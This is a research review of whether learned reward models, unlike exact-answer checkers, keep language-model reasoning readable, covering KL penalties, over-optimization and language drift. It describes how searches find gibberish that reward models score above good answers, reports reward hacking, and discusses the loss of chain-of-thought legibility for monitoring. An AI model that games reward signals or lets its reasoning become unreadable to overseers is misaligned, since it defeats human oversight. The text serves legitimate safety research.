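# Do learned reward models keep language models close to human-like text?

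## Two kinds of reward and the claim about drift

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text in a large collection of web pages, books and code, then adjust it to answer questions and solve problems. Much of this adjustment uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

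The scores come mainly from two sources. One is a second neural network, which developers train to predict which of several responses a person would prefer. The other is a short program that checks whether the final answer is correct. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model trained on scores from such programs alone, and its written working was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Some researchers have since suspected that scoring by predicted preference unintentionally kept models close to ordinary human writing, and that scoring by correctness lets them drift away from it. The question matters in practice because developers read a model's working to catch misbehaviour, which they can do only while it stays readable.

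### From base model to policy

A base model, which has had no training after pretraining, can only continue text. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) gave small base models school maths problems. After giving an answer, the models kept writing new questions and answers until they hit the length limit.

Reinforcement learning treats the same network as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on the method, explains how to get this policy from a language model. A language model assigns a probability to any string, so the probability of a response is the probability of the prompt plus response divided by the probability of the prompt alone. If a model gives "Knock knock" a probability of ten in a million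 and "Knock knock. Who's there?" nine in a million, the response has probability 0.9. This calculation doesn't change the network, but training can then raise or lower that probability.

### What each reward scores

A preference reward model learns from comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of the same passage and asked them to pick the best one (for one task, the most positive and happy). They then fitted a network that gives each continuation a score. The exponential of a continuation's score, divided by the sum of all four exponentials, predicts how often people pick it. Scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 predict that people pick the first continuation 71% of the time, and so do scores of 12, 10, 10 and 10, because only the differences between scores affect the prediction. The comparisons provide evidence only about differences between texts that people saw. The network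 also scores texts unlike any of these, but no data support those scores.

The judge can be a model instead of a person. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had an earlier model compare each pair of responses four times, then trained one of their reward models on the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner. Training a policy against a preference reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even when the judge is an AI.

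Lambert compares the two rewards in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. If a user asks a model to explain opportunity cost, it might describe someone who studies for an hour and gives up an hour's wages. No single wording is right, so a reward model has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. If the user asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a line of code can extract the boxed number at the end of the response and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Unit tests do the same for programming tasks. A Fibonacci function gets a reward of 1 if fib(10) returns 55 and the other tests pass.

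A program of this kind is an exact-answer checker, and training a model with one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the primes example, the reward depends only on the boxed number. The text a model writes before its final answer is its reasoning, or chain of thought. A response with the same boxed number would still earn a reward of 1 if the additions in its reasoning were written half in Chinese or in a shorthand no reader could decode.

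In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture from the same course, Lambert gives the usual order of training as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning (further training to imitate chosen example responses), then RLHF, then RLVR. He adds that the clean split between the two rewards is a teaching device and rare in practice, since developers now mix checkers, reward models and written rubrics in one recipe. There are therefore few examples that show what a checker does on its own.

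DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best known of them. Guo and colleagues trained it from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, rewarding only correct answers and the proper placing of the reasoning between tags. They reported that it was strong at mathematics, but that its responses were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages unprompted. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added supervised fine-tuning on conversational examples, a reward for keeping to one language and, late in training, preference reward models.

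### Two versions of the claim

Drift is the gradual movement of a policy's writing away from ordinary human text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere, comes close to claiming that learned reward models limit drift. It argues that under older training methods, humans had written or judged nearly all of the data that exerted pressure on a model. Training on outcomes lacks that property and "might no longer incentivise legibility", meaning how easily a human reader can follow the text. This argument combines two influences. Text that humans wrote enters through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, while text that humans judged enters through RLHF, and only the second influence involves reward models.

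Reward models could have kept language human-like in two ways. In the direct version of the claim, they score strange text low. Raters prefer responses they can read, the reward model learns this preference, and a policy whose prose became harder to read would lose reward straight away. A checker would not correct this drift, which is hardly controversial. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) starts from the premise that verifiable rewards leave large dimensions of quality unconstrained, and adds a signal learned from human demonstrations to constrain them. It is less clear whether reward models penalize strange text, including kinds that no rater ever saw.

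The indirect version starts from the opposite premise, that reward models are unreliable far from their training data. If a policy is optimized too hard against a reward model, the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls, which is called over-optimization. Developers guard against this with a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from a reference policy. The reference policy is an earlier version of the same model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it is often the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The distance between the two is measured by KL divergence, the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy is to produce each response than the reference policy is. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) uses the penalty partly to stop outputs from becoming too different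 from those the reward model saw in training.

For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only style, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. If the indirect version is right, the penalty was a precaution against bad reward models, and readable prose was a side effect.

The drift penalty is less necessary when a checker gives the reward, because a policy has a much harder time getting a checker to accept a wrong sum than getting a reward model to score a bad essay highly. Lambert reports that developers usually set the penalty to zero in RLVR on single-turn maths, although they are now bringing it back for stability in long training runs on multi-step tasks. The switch from RLHF to RLVR therefore often changed both the reward and the penalty.

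### The rival explanation

Perhaps neither change had much effect, and drift instead comes from the base model's data, pressure on length, unstable training, or the text a run starts with.

Guo and colleagues tend to attribute the language mixing to the base model's data, because DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which they trained both of their models, learned mostly from Chinese and English. Work cited in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found something similar in other models, whose reasoning reverted to their dominant language as reinforcement learning went on. This drift fits the claim poorly because it moves towards the bulk of the pretraining text.

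Length pressure is a penalty on long responses, which favours clipped and compressed reasoning regardless of how the answer is rewarded. Korbak and colleagues mention that such a penalty might lead a model to cut important steps. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training gives an example of instability. Higher sampling temperatures, which make the model's word choices more random, produced incoherent text, so Guo and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7. The starting text can also affect how a model writes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while DeepSeek-R1 more often writes "I" because DeepSeek's staff had wanted first-person reasoning in the examples for supervised fine-tuning.

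The rival explanation is a list of factors, so it can be made to fit almost any result. It can be tested only by naming one factor in advance and varying it while keeping the reward fixed.

### What each account predicts

The three accounts come apart when reward and distance limit vary separately.

| Training set-up | Direct version: reward models score strange text low | Indirect version: the distance limit does the work | Rival explanation: data, length pressure, instability or starting text |
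|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, no limit | Drifts | Drifts | Drifts only where one of these factors is at work |
| Checker, with limit | Drifts as far as the limit allows | Stays close | Keeps the reference policy's habits, language mixing included |
| Reward model, no limit | Stays readable | Drifts towards whatever the reward model wrongly scores high | Same as a checker without a limit |
| Reward model, with limit | Stays readable | Stays close | Same as a checker with a limit |

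Most casual comparisons set a model from the first row against one from the last, where the direct and indirect versions of the claim make the same prediction. The fact that RLHF models write clean English and RLVR models sometimes do not therefore cannot show which version is right. The informative cases are a checker with a limit and a reward model without one.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero fits neither checker row neatly. Its training included a KL penalty with a small coefficient of 0.001, but Guo and colleagues replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift but did not tie the final model to the base model. Reasoning models are usually trained with checkers, but they can also belong in the lower rows, since *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes training with long chains of thought on general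 prompts against a reward model.

### Three meanings of "human-like"

The claim that reward models keep text human-like can mean that they keep it readable, statistically similar to what people write, or appealing to raters. These properties often occur together, but much of the confusion comes from cases where they don't.

Sullivan and Koller give "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" as an example of the house style of Anthropic's Claude models. It means that only owners can merge. A programmer can understand the sentence, but hardly anyone would write it. Language mixing, by contrast, is common among bilingual people, who often switch languages mid-conversation, so Sullivan and Koller doubt whether it counts as drift at all. But a reader who knows only one of the languages still can't follow the mixed text.

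Raters' preferences are a third matter. In the summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, people preferred the trained model's summaries to reference summaries written by humans, even though the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five strong reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as a bias towards the styles of particular models. A policy that exploits those biases earns higher reward, though not necessarily higher human ratings, as it moves away from how people write.

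The distinction also affects measurement. Sullivan and Koller define drift as the expected KL divergence between human language and the model's output. Nobody has the full distribution of human language, so this can't be computed, and they measured legibility instead. Three small chat models read part of a reasoning trace, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. This is a reasonable substitute, but it tests whether other language models can follow the text, and human readers might do better or worse.

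Each version of the claim also depends on its own assumption. The direct version assumes that people can read the text raters like. The indirect version assumes that text close to the reference policy's is close to human writing, which holds only if the reference policy produced human-like text. Legibility also does not make the reasoning true, because a readable trace can still leave out how the model reached its answer.

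## What preference reward models favour and how they score strange text

Researchers can test whether a reward model penalises strange text by scoring such text directly, without training a policy for ordinary use. Random nonsense scores badly in these tests, but a search can find nonsense that scores far above a good answer.

### What the pairwise loss teaches

Most preference reward models learn from pairs of responses. For a pair, the formula that Ziegler and colleagues applied to four responses becomes the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

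P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the model predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 0.88. If both score 3, the probability is 0.5. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, averaged over all pairs. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.13, and training moves the scores a little further apart. If the rater picks B, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores towards each other about seven times as strongly.

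The score a reward model gives to a text outside the training pairs has no effect on this loss. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is a × helpfulness + b × readability, where readability runs from 0 for gibberish to 1 for clear prose. If both responses in every pair are clear, the readability terms cancel, and the loss is the same whether b is 5, 0 or −5. But gibberish scores five points lower than equally helpful clear prose if b is 5, and five points higher if b is −5.

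Real preference data are less clean than this. Some rejected responses are badly written, and those pairs push b upwards. Real reward models also start from a pretrained language model, so their value of b isn't random. How they score unfamiliar text depends on how the pretrained network generalizes, which might well favour ordinary prose, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual result: because the preference data are limited, the learned reward model can overestimate responses that people dislike.

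Bukharin and colleagues tested how far the training data determine a reward model's scores. They treated a strong reward model as the ground truth, used it to label an existing set of comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Two of the smaller models differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, the size of their disagreement was almost uncorrelated with response quality (−0.05). On responses that a search had chosen to make them disagree, the correlation was −0.70, so larger disagreements went with worse responses. For every test prompt, the search found a response that one of the small models scored above the starting policy's average and the ground-truth model scored at least 1.96 standard deviations below it. So two reward models with the same architecture and training data can give very different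 scores to the same bad text.

### Familiar text has an advantage

The direct version depends on raters disliking strange text, and there is good reason to think they do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which annotators favoured the responses that were more probable under a base model, even when the alternatives were equally correct. This is called typicality bias. A reward model that predicted these annotators perfectly would have the same bias, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove it. Base models learn to predict mostly human text, so they assign low probability to reasoning in a private shorthand, and annotators with this bias would tend to mark it down. Language mixing is a harder case, because a base model trained heavily on both Chinese and English may predict a switch between them better than most readers would.

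Developers often use the verdicts of AI judges to train reward models, as DeepSeek did. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked language models to judge pairs of chatbot responses from 33,000 dialogues that people had already judged. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other one. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. People preferred the chatbot that simply listed some, while GPT-4 picked its own response, which began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects.

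The likely cause is familiarity. Wataoka and colleagues measured each response's perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for a language model to predict. (A model that gives every next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.) They could do this for six open models but not for GPT-4. Four of the six judges favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and the advantage was about as large when another model had written the response. Later tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gave the same result. The comparison with people matters because predictable responses may often be better, in which case some preference for them would be justified.

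Some reward models score common words higher than rare ones. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of a word in the model's vocabulary, so there were about 128,000 answers for each Llama-based model and 256,000 for each Gemma-based one. Words that are more common in English scored higher in eight of the ten models, and in all ten when the question asked about the "best" thing. Some of this effect came from positive words being common. After the researchers controlled for whether a word was positive or negative, the result depended on the question. The effect remained statistically significant in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst".

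There is less evidence on languages. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), earlier studies found that AI judges give lower scores to responses in languages with little training data, possibly because such text has high perplexity. That doesn't show that a judge would penalize a Chinese phrase in the middle of English reasoning. Chinese has plenty of training data, so the phrase may be quite easy to predict for a judge that can process both languages.

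The newest evidence weakens the idea that preference training makes models favour familiar text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. Each family has a base model, a supervised fine-tuned model, and a model further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At every stage, the model judged 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family. The researchers measured how much a judge's choice shifted towards a story as it became more predictable, with length held fixed.

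Training hardly changed the judges' choices. When judges were asked which story was better, the best estimate for each trained judge was that its preference for predictable stories had grown by less than one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the data can't rule out a larger increase, but the upper bound for an average pair was 2.7 points. The OLMo-2 base model already slightly favoured predictable stories before preference training, while Zephyr's DPO judge, if anything, leaned towards less predictable ones. These judges were small language models answering a question, and a network trained only to score responses might behave differently. Still, any preference AI judges have for familiar text seems to come more from pretraining than from preference training.

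In the same experiment, whether a judge penalized nonsense could depend on a single word in its instructions. Each judge compared real stories with the same words in scrambled order. Every judge passed when asked which story was "better". When asked which was "more creative", both base models passed and every trained judge failed, with Zephyr's supervised fine-tuned judge picking the scrambled version 87% of the time.

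### Nonsense that outscores good answers

Reward models usually give random nonsense low scores. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, 2026) fed random sequences of 2,048 tokens to a Llama-based reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The sequences scored −3.42 on average, against +17.48 for GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, and none beat GPT-5's answer. On this evidence alone, reward models seem to keep language models close to human-like text directly, by giving strange text low scores.

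The trouble starts when a search optimizes for high scores. Zhang and colleagues set up a search that could reach text no person would write. A language model writes an ordinary response, a fixed mapping converts each of its token numbers to a different token, and the reward model scores the resulting jumble. The mapping either uses another model's vocabulary list or shuffles the vocabulary at random. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model so that its jumbles score higher, with no KL penalty. The researchers trained on 10,000 real user prompts and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each.

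| Text that the reward model scored | Average score, Llama-based reward model | Average score, Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Optimized gibberish, another model's vocabulary | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Optimized gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | +14.81 |

Each reward model has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within one model. The Llama-based model scored 97.6% of the responses written through another model's vocabulary above GPT-5's answer, along with all 800 of those written through the shuffled vocabulary. For the Qwen-based model, the figures were 97.9% and 92.9%, respectively. When one prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the winning response repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75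 and GPT-5's story scored 30.63, so scraps of foreign languages don't lower a score by themselves.

This doesn't mean that an ordinary policy would end up writing such text. The mapping made the search start from gibberish, and the shuffled jumbles scored −18.15 on average before any training. A policy that starts from readable English would probably have to pass through text with very low scores to reach high-scoring gibberish. At least one of the high-scoring regions is also narrow. When Zhang and colleagues cut the responses written through another model's vocabulary from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, their score from the Llama-based model fell from above +30 to about +7, well below GPT-5's average. The experiment does show that reward models have not learned a general rule against unreadable text.

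Bukharin and colleagues ran a search closer to normal training. They trained an ordinary chat model to score well on one reward model and badly on another, without altering its output. An attack succeeded if the target reward model scored the trained model's response above an ordinary one but human judges thought it was worse. Attacks on three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, with 50 samples for each. The smallest gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation. AI judges spotted fewer of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures. A 405-billion-parameter version of Llama counted only 24% of the attacks on that model as successes, perhaps because the same text misled the judge too.

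Plain optimization did much less damage. When the same team trained a policy on a reward model for three times as long as it took to get the best results, people judged the attack a success in only 18% to 24% of cases. In their experiment with a known true reward, the over-trained policy often still wrote good responses, with quirks such as too much formatting. This suggests that flaws in reward models are common but that ordinary training does not quickly reach the worst ones.

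Christian and colleagues found milder strangeness at the top of the scale. They used an automatic search to find longer answers that scored highly under a 2-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma. For "What is the best thing ever?", one top answer ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Meaningless programming terms scored lowest. The model rewarded warm, on-topic text even when it was ungrammatical. A low score isn't a reliable sign of unreadable text either. Among one-word answers to the "greatest thing" question, a Llama-based reward model with 3 billion parameters put both code fragments such as ".assertFalse" and the word "homosexuals" at the bottom. The Gemma-based model, from the same developer, ranked slurs and words for violence lowest. The researchers think these words are over-represented among the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data.

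Christian and colleagues also had the ten reward models rank thousands of things, people and concepts that internet users had already ranked. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the internet users. The users weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't. Since the models agree only moderately about familiar words, they are unlikely to agree consistently about strange ones.

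### What preference training does to writing

On several measures, models trained on preferences write less like people than base models do, which suggests that reward models don't keep text statistically close to human writing.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared the base version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the chat version, which Meta had trained partly on human preferences. Both models were given the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and asked to continue them. The chat model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the people who had written the real second halves.

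The researchers then tested whether raters like such words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in African countries where AI companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts matched for length, one with many of the words that the chat model overuses and one with few. In the 4,039 ratings left after Juzek and Ward removed careless answers, raters picked the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. In the pairwise formula, that preference is a score difference of only 0.1 points. But because the preference is consistent across many prompts, a policy trained to raise its score can come to use the words heavily. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns of a related risk, that reward models may amplify slight stylistic skews in their training data.

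This evidence has a few weaknesses. Some of the 814 words, such as "radar", probably came from the topics of the abstracts. The raters also didn't favour "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. In pairs where only the version with more of the words was likely to contain it, they chose that version 46.6% of the time, perhaps because they had learned to recognize it as a sign of AI writing. Meta's chat training also included supervised fine-tuning and other changes. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause word overuse, but their comparison can't rule them out.

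Models trained to follow instructions also differ from people in grammar. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes an experiment that measured 66 linguistic features in models' continuations of human-written passages. The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses (such as "leaving the room in silence") two to five times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives 1.5 to 2 times as often. Llama base models were closer to the human writing than their instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that training after pretraining moved the models away from it.

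Other comparisons find the same gap but don't show its cause. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays that people wrote alone, and a third more adjectives. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models on five kinds of writing. None matched the human pattern of linguistic features, even when given up to three human examples to copy. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer models write longer sentences than journalists do, with less varied words and grammar. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) studied the overuse of sentences built on "not X, but Y" and identifies human feedback as the probable main cause, though this is an inference because the study had no base models for comparison.

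Nik Khah and Bahreini measured the effects of different stages of training separately. They had each model write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. One measure was how predictable the stories were to the base model of the other family, which shares no training with the model that wrote them. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning made OLMo-2's stories 9.2% less surprising and Zephyr's 24.9% less surprising. Preference training with DPO then slightly reversed the change, leaving drops of 7.0% and 24.0%. So most of the general move towards predictable text came from imitating example responses during supervised fine-tuning.

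The other measure compared how predictable the stories were to each family's fully trained model and to its base model. A lower figure means that the text was more predictable to the trained model relative to the base model. DPO lowered the figure for OLMo-2's stories from −0.12 after supervised fine-tuning to −0.57, and for Zephyr's from −0.14 to −0.33. Some of the shift is an artefact, since a model's own writing is easy for it to predict. That can't explain the OLMo-2 change, because neither of the scoring models wrote those stories. Preference training seems to have strengthened each family's own style without making the text easier for an outside model to predict. OLMo-2's last training stage, which used checkable answers, changed the figure very little, from −0.57 to −0.58. This hints that some training on exact answers can leave ordinary prose alone, though a story about a phone call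 is weak evidence of how a model writes when it works through a proof.

A preference for longer answers is another well-known effect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that AI judges favoured longer responses even when they were less clear or less accurate. Judges that correctly called two identical answers a tie still failed a test with repetitive lists. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that post-training made their judges more sensitive to length, which would make the problem worse if developers used those judges to produce training data. Padded text is easy to follow sentence by sentence, but readers have to get through more of it to find the point.

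Variety tends to fall too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF produces less varied output than supervised fine-tuning, and attributes this to annotators' preference for familiar content. Variety doesn't always fall, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some fine-tuned models were more varied than the text they were trained to match. Less variety makes a model's output less like human writing, but a narrow range of fluent responses might still be readable.

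### Appeal, readability and resemblance

The pairwise loss trains a reward model to predict which response raters will choose, so it directly targets appeal to raters but not resemblance to human writing. In the usual set-up, as Christian and colleagues describe it, the rater compares two responses that language models wrote. If both use "nuanced" too often, the rater's choice can't teach the reward model that people rarely use the word. A reward model could therefore keep a policy's writing appealing throughout training while the writing moved steadily away from human text, and evidence on words and grammar suggests this has happened.

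Readability is harder to classify, because raters usually have to read a response to like it. Where the training pairs include some badly written responses, a reward model can learn to prefer clear prose, and the low scores for random tokens suggest that this preference extends fairly far beyond the pairs. It is weakest for text that keeps some features raters like and loses others. The unpunctuated responses that the 340-billion-parameter reward model overrated are a mild example, since a patient reader could still follow them. Drift in reasoning would probably begin with similar small losses, such as dropped articles, clipped sentences or a stray foreign word. None of the scoring experiments above tested that kind of text on its own, so it is unclear whether a reward model would penalise drift early enough for a small penalty to reverse it.

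Developers can make a reward model better at scoring strange text by changing its training pairs. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, each with an ordinary response as the winner and one of their adversarial responses as the loser. After two rounds, their search could no longer find successful attacks. Policies trained on the new reward models also kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as before. The models' overall score on RewardBench hardly changed, from 83.3 to 84.0, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the weakness or the repair. By the same logic, pairs with clear reasoning as the winner and clipped or language-mixed reasoning as the loser should teach a reward model to penalize drift, if the reasoning is part of the text it scores.

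## How distance limits keep a policy near its starting point

Reward models can score nonsense very highly, but ordinary training against them does not quickly produce it. The indirect version of the claim attributes this to the limits developers put on how far a policy may move. The main limit is the KL penalty. Its effect can be stated exactly in mathematical terms, and a small example can show which kinds of drift it prevents.

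### The best policy under a KL penalty

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the usual training objective, which is the policy's average reward minus a charge for its distance from the reference policy:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. KL divergence measures that distance, in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. A policy that always gives the same response is 1.2 nats away if the reference policy gave that response 30% of the time, and 13.8 nats away if it gave that response one time in a million.

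To find the policy with the highest objective, write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y, q(y) for the reference policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is then the sum, over all responses, of

p(y) × [r(y) − β log(p(y)/q(y))]

At the best policy, moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another can't raise this sum. That is true only if the bracket has the same value for every response. (The derivative also contains a term −β, but it is the same for all of them.) Setting the bracket equal to a constant and solving for p(y) gives

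p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing this formula for response A by the same formula for response B removes Z:

p(A)/p(B) = q(A)/q(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If A and B have the same reward, the exponential is 1, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy. If their rewards differ, the ratio shifts toward the response with the higher reward, and it shifts more as β gets smaller.

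### An example with four responses

Suppose a maths question has only four possible responses, with the reference probabilities in the table below. A checker gives 1 to both correct answers and 0 to the rest. A reward model scores the clear correct answer above the other two sensible ones, but mistakenly scores gibberish highest.

| Response | Reference policy | Checker's reward | Best policy, checker, β = 0.2 | Reward model's score | Best policy, reward model, β = 0.2 | Best policy, reward model, β = 0.1 |
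|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 30% | 1 | 74.2% | 1.0 | 84.8% | 0.06% |
| Mixed languages, correct | 10% | 1 | 24.7% | 0.2 | 0.5% | under 0.001% |
| Clear but wrong | 60% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.4 | 8.4% | under 0.001% |
| Gibberish | 0.0001% | 0 | almost 0 | 3.0 | 6.2% | 99.94% |

Under the checker, the penalty keeps clear and mixed-language correct answers at the reference policy's ratio of 3 to 1 for every value of β. Mixed-language answers still rise from 10% of all responses to about 25%, because the wrong answers, which were all clear, have nearly disappeared. Lowering β further makes little difference. The shares approach 75% and 25%, and the policy never gets more than 0.92 nats from the reference.

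Without the penalty (β = 0), any split of probability between the two correct answers earns the full reward, so a policy that always mixes languages scores as well as one that never does. In theory, even a tiny penalty makes the reference policy's 3-to-1 split the single best one.

The reward model nearly eliminates language mixing, as the direct version predicts, because it scores mixed answers low. Its mistakenly high score for gibberish matters much more. At β = 0.2, a policy that wrote only gibberish would get a reward of 3.0 and a penalty of 2.76 for its distance of 13.8 nats, for a net score of 0.24. A policy that gave only the clear correct answer would have a net score of 0.76. At β = 0.1, the net scores are 1.62 for gibberish and 0.88 for the clear correct answer. Gibberish scores higher once β falls below about 0.16, so a modest cut in β turns a policy that is right 85% of the time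 into one that writes almost nothing but gibberish.

Gibberish is usually far less likely than one in a million under the reference policy. Suppose a response has 2,048 tokens and the reference policy gave each of them a probability of one in 10,000. Each token adds 9.2 nats to the distance, for a total of about 18,900. Even with β at 0.01, the penalty is 189 points of reward. In the gibberish experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the best optimized nonsense beat GPT-5's answers by about 26 points on average.

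Small changes add little to the penalty by comparison. If the reference policy writes a Chinese word at a given point in one response out of 20, a policy that always writes it there adds 3 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.03 points at the same β. A KL penalty therefore strongly discourages gibberish but only weakly discourages an occasional switch of language, especially in a model whose starting point already switches sometimes.

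### Quality rises and then falls

In the example, the reward model makes one known mistake. Real reward models make many, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured their combined effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate thousands of responses at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then trained GPT-3 policies, which had already learned to imitate human-written examples, to score well on a proxy.

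The proxy score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

gain = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. By this formula, the policy has lost everything it gained by the time its KL distance is about 7.4 times the distance at the peak. Larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

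This result supports the premise of the indirect version, that reward models become unreliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. It is weaker evidence about readability, because the gold model was itself a reward model. A falling gold score means that the responses became less appealing to a simulated rater. They may have become harder to read, or just longer or more repetitive.

Gao and colleagues also tested the penalty itself. Without it, the policy's distance from its starting point grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With it, training settled at a shorter distance, but the gold score at any given distance was the same, so the effect was like stopping training early. The penalized policies also reached higher proxy scores at the same distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers therefore set the penalty to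 zero in all their other experiments, though they warned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings.

If this finding is general, developers can keep the distance short with either the penalty or a short training run. DeepSeek used both. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's last reinforcement learning stage had 1,700 steps but used preference rewards only in the final 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained on rewards from checkers, ran for 26 times as many steps as those 400. Developers have less reason to limit the distance or stop training when the reward is exact.

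KL distance is also an imperfect measure of how much a policy's behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Picking the best of 1,000 moves the output only 5.9 nats from the starting policy, and reinforcement learning had to move much further to get the same improvement. They point out that a small, well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially, while some large changes affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. A policy's KL distance from its starting point is therefore not a reliable sign of how strange its text has become.

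### Rare errors of enormous size

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows mathematically that whether a penalty protects against a reward model's mistakes depends on how often very large mistakes occur in the reference policy's own output. Such mistakes are vanishingly rare when the error is light-tailed, as in a bell curve, and much more common, though still rare, when it is heavy-tailed.

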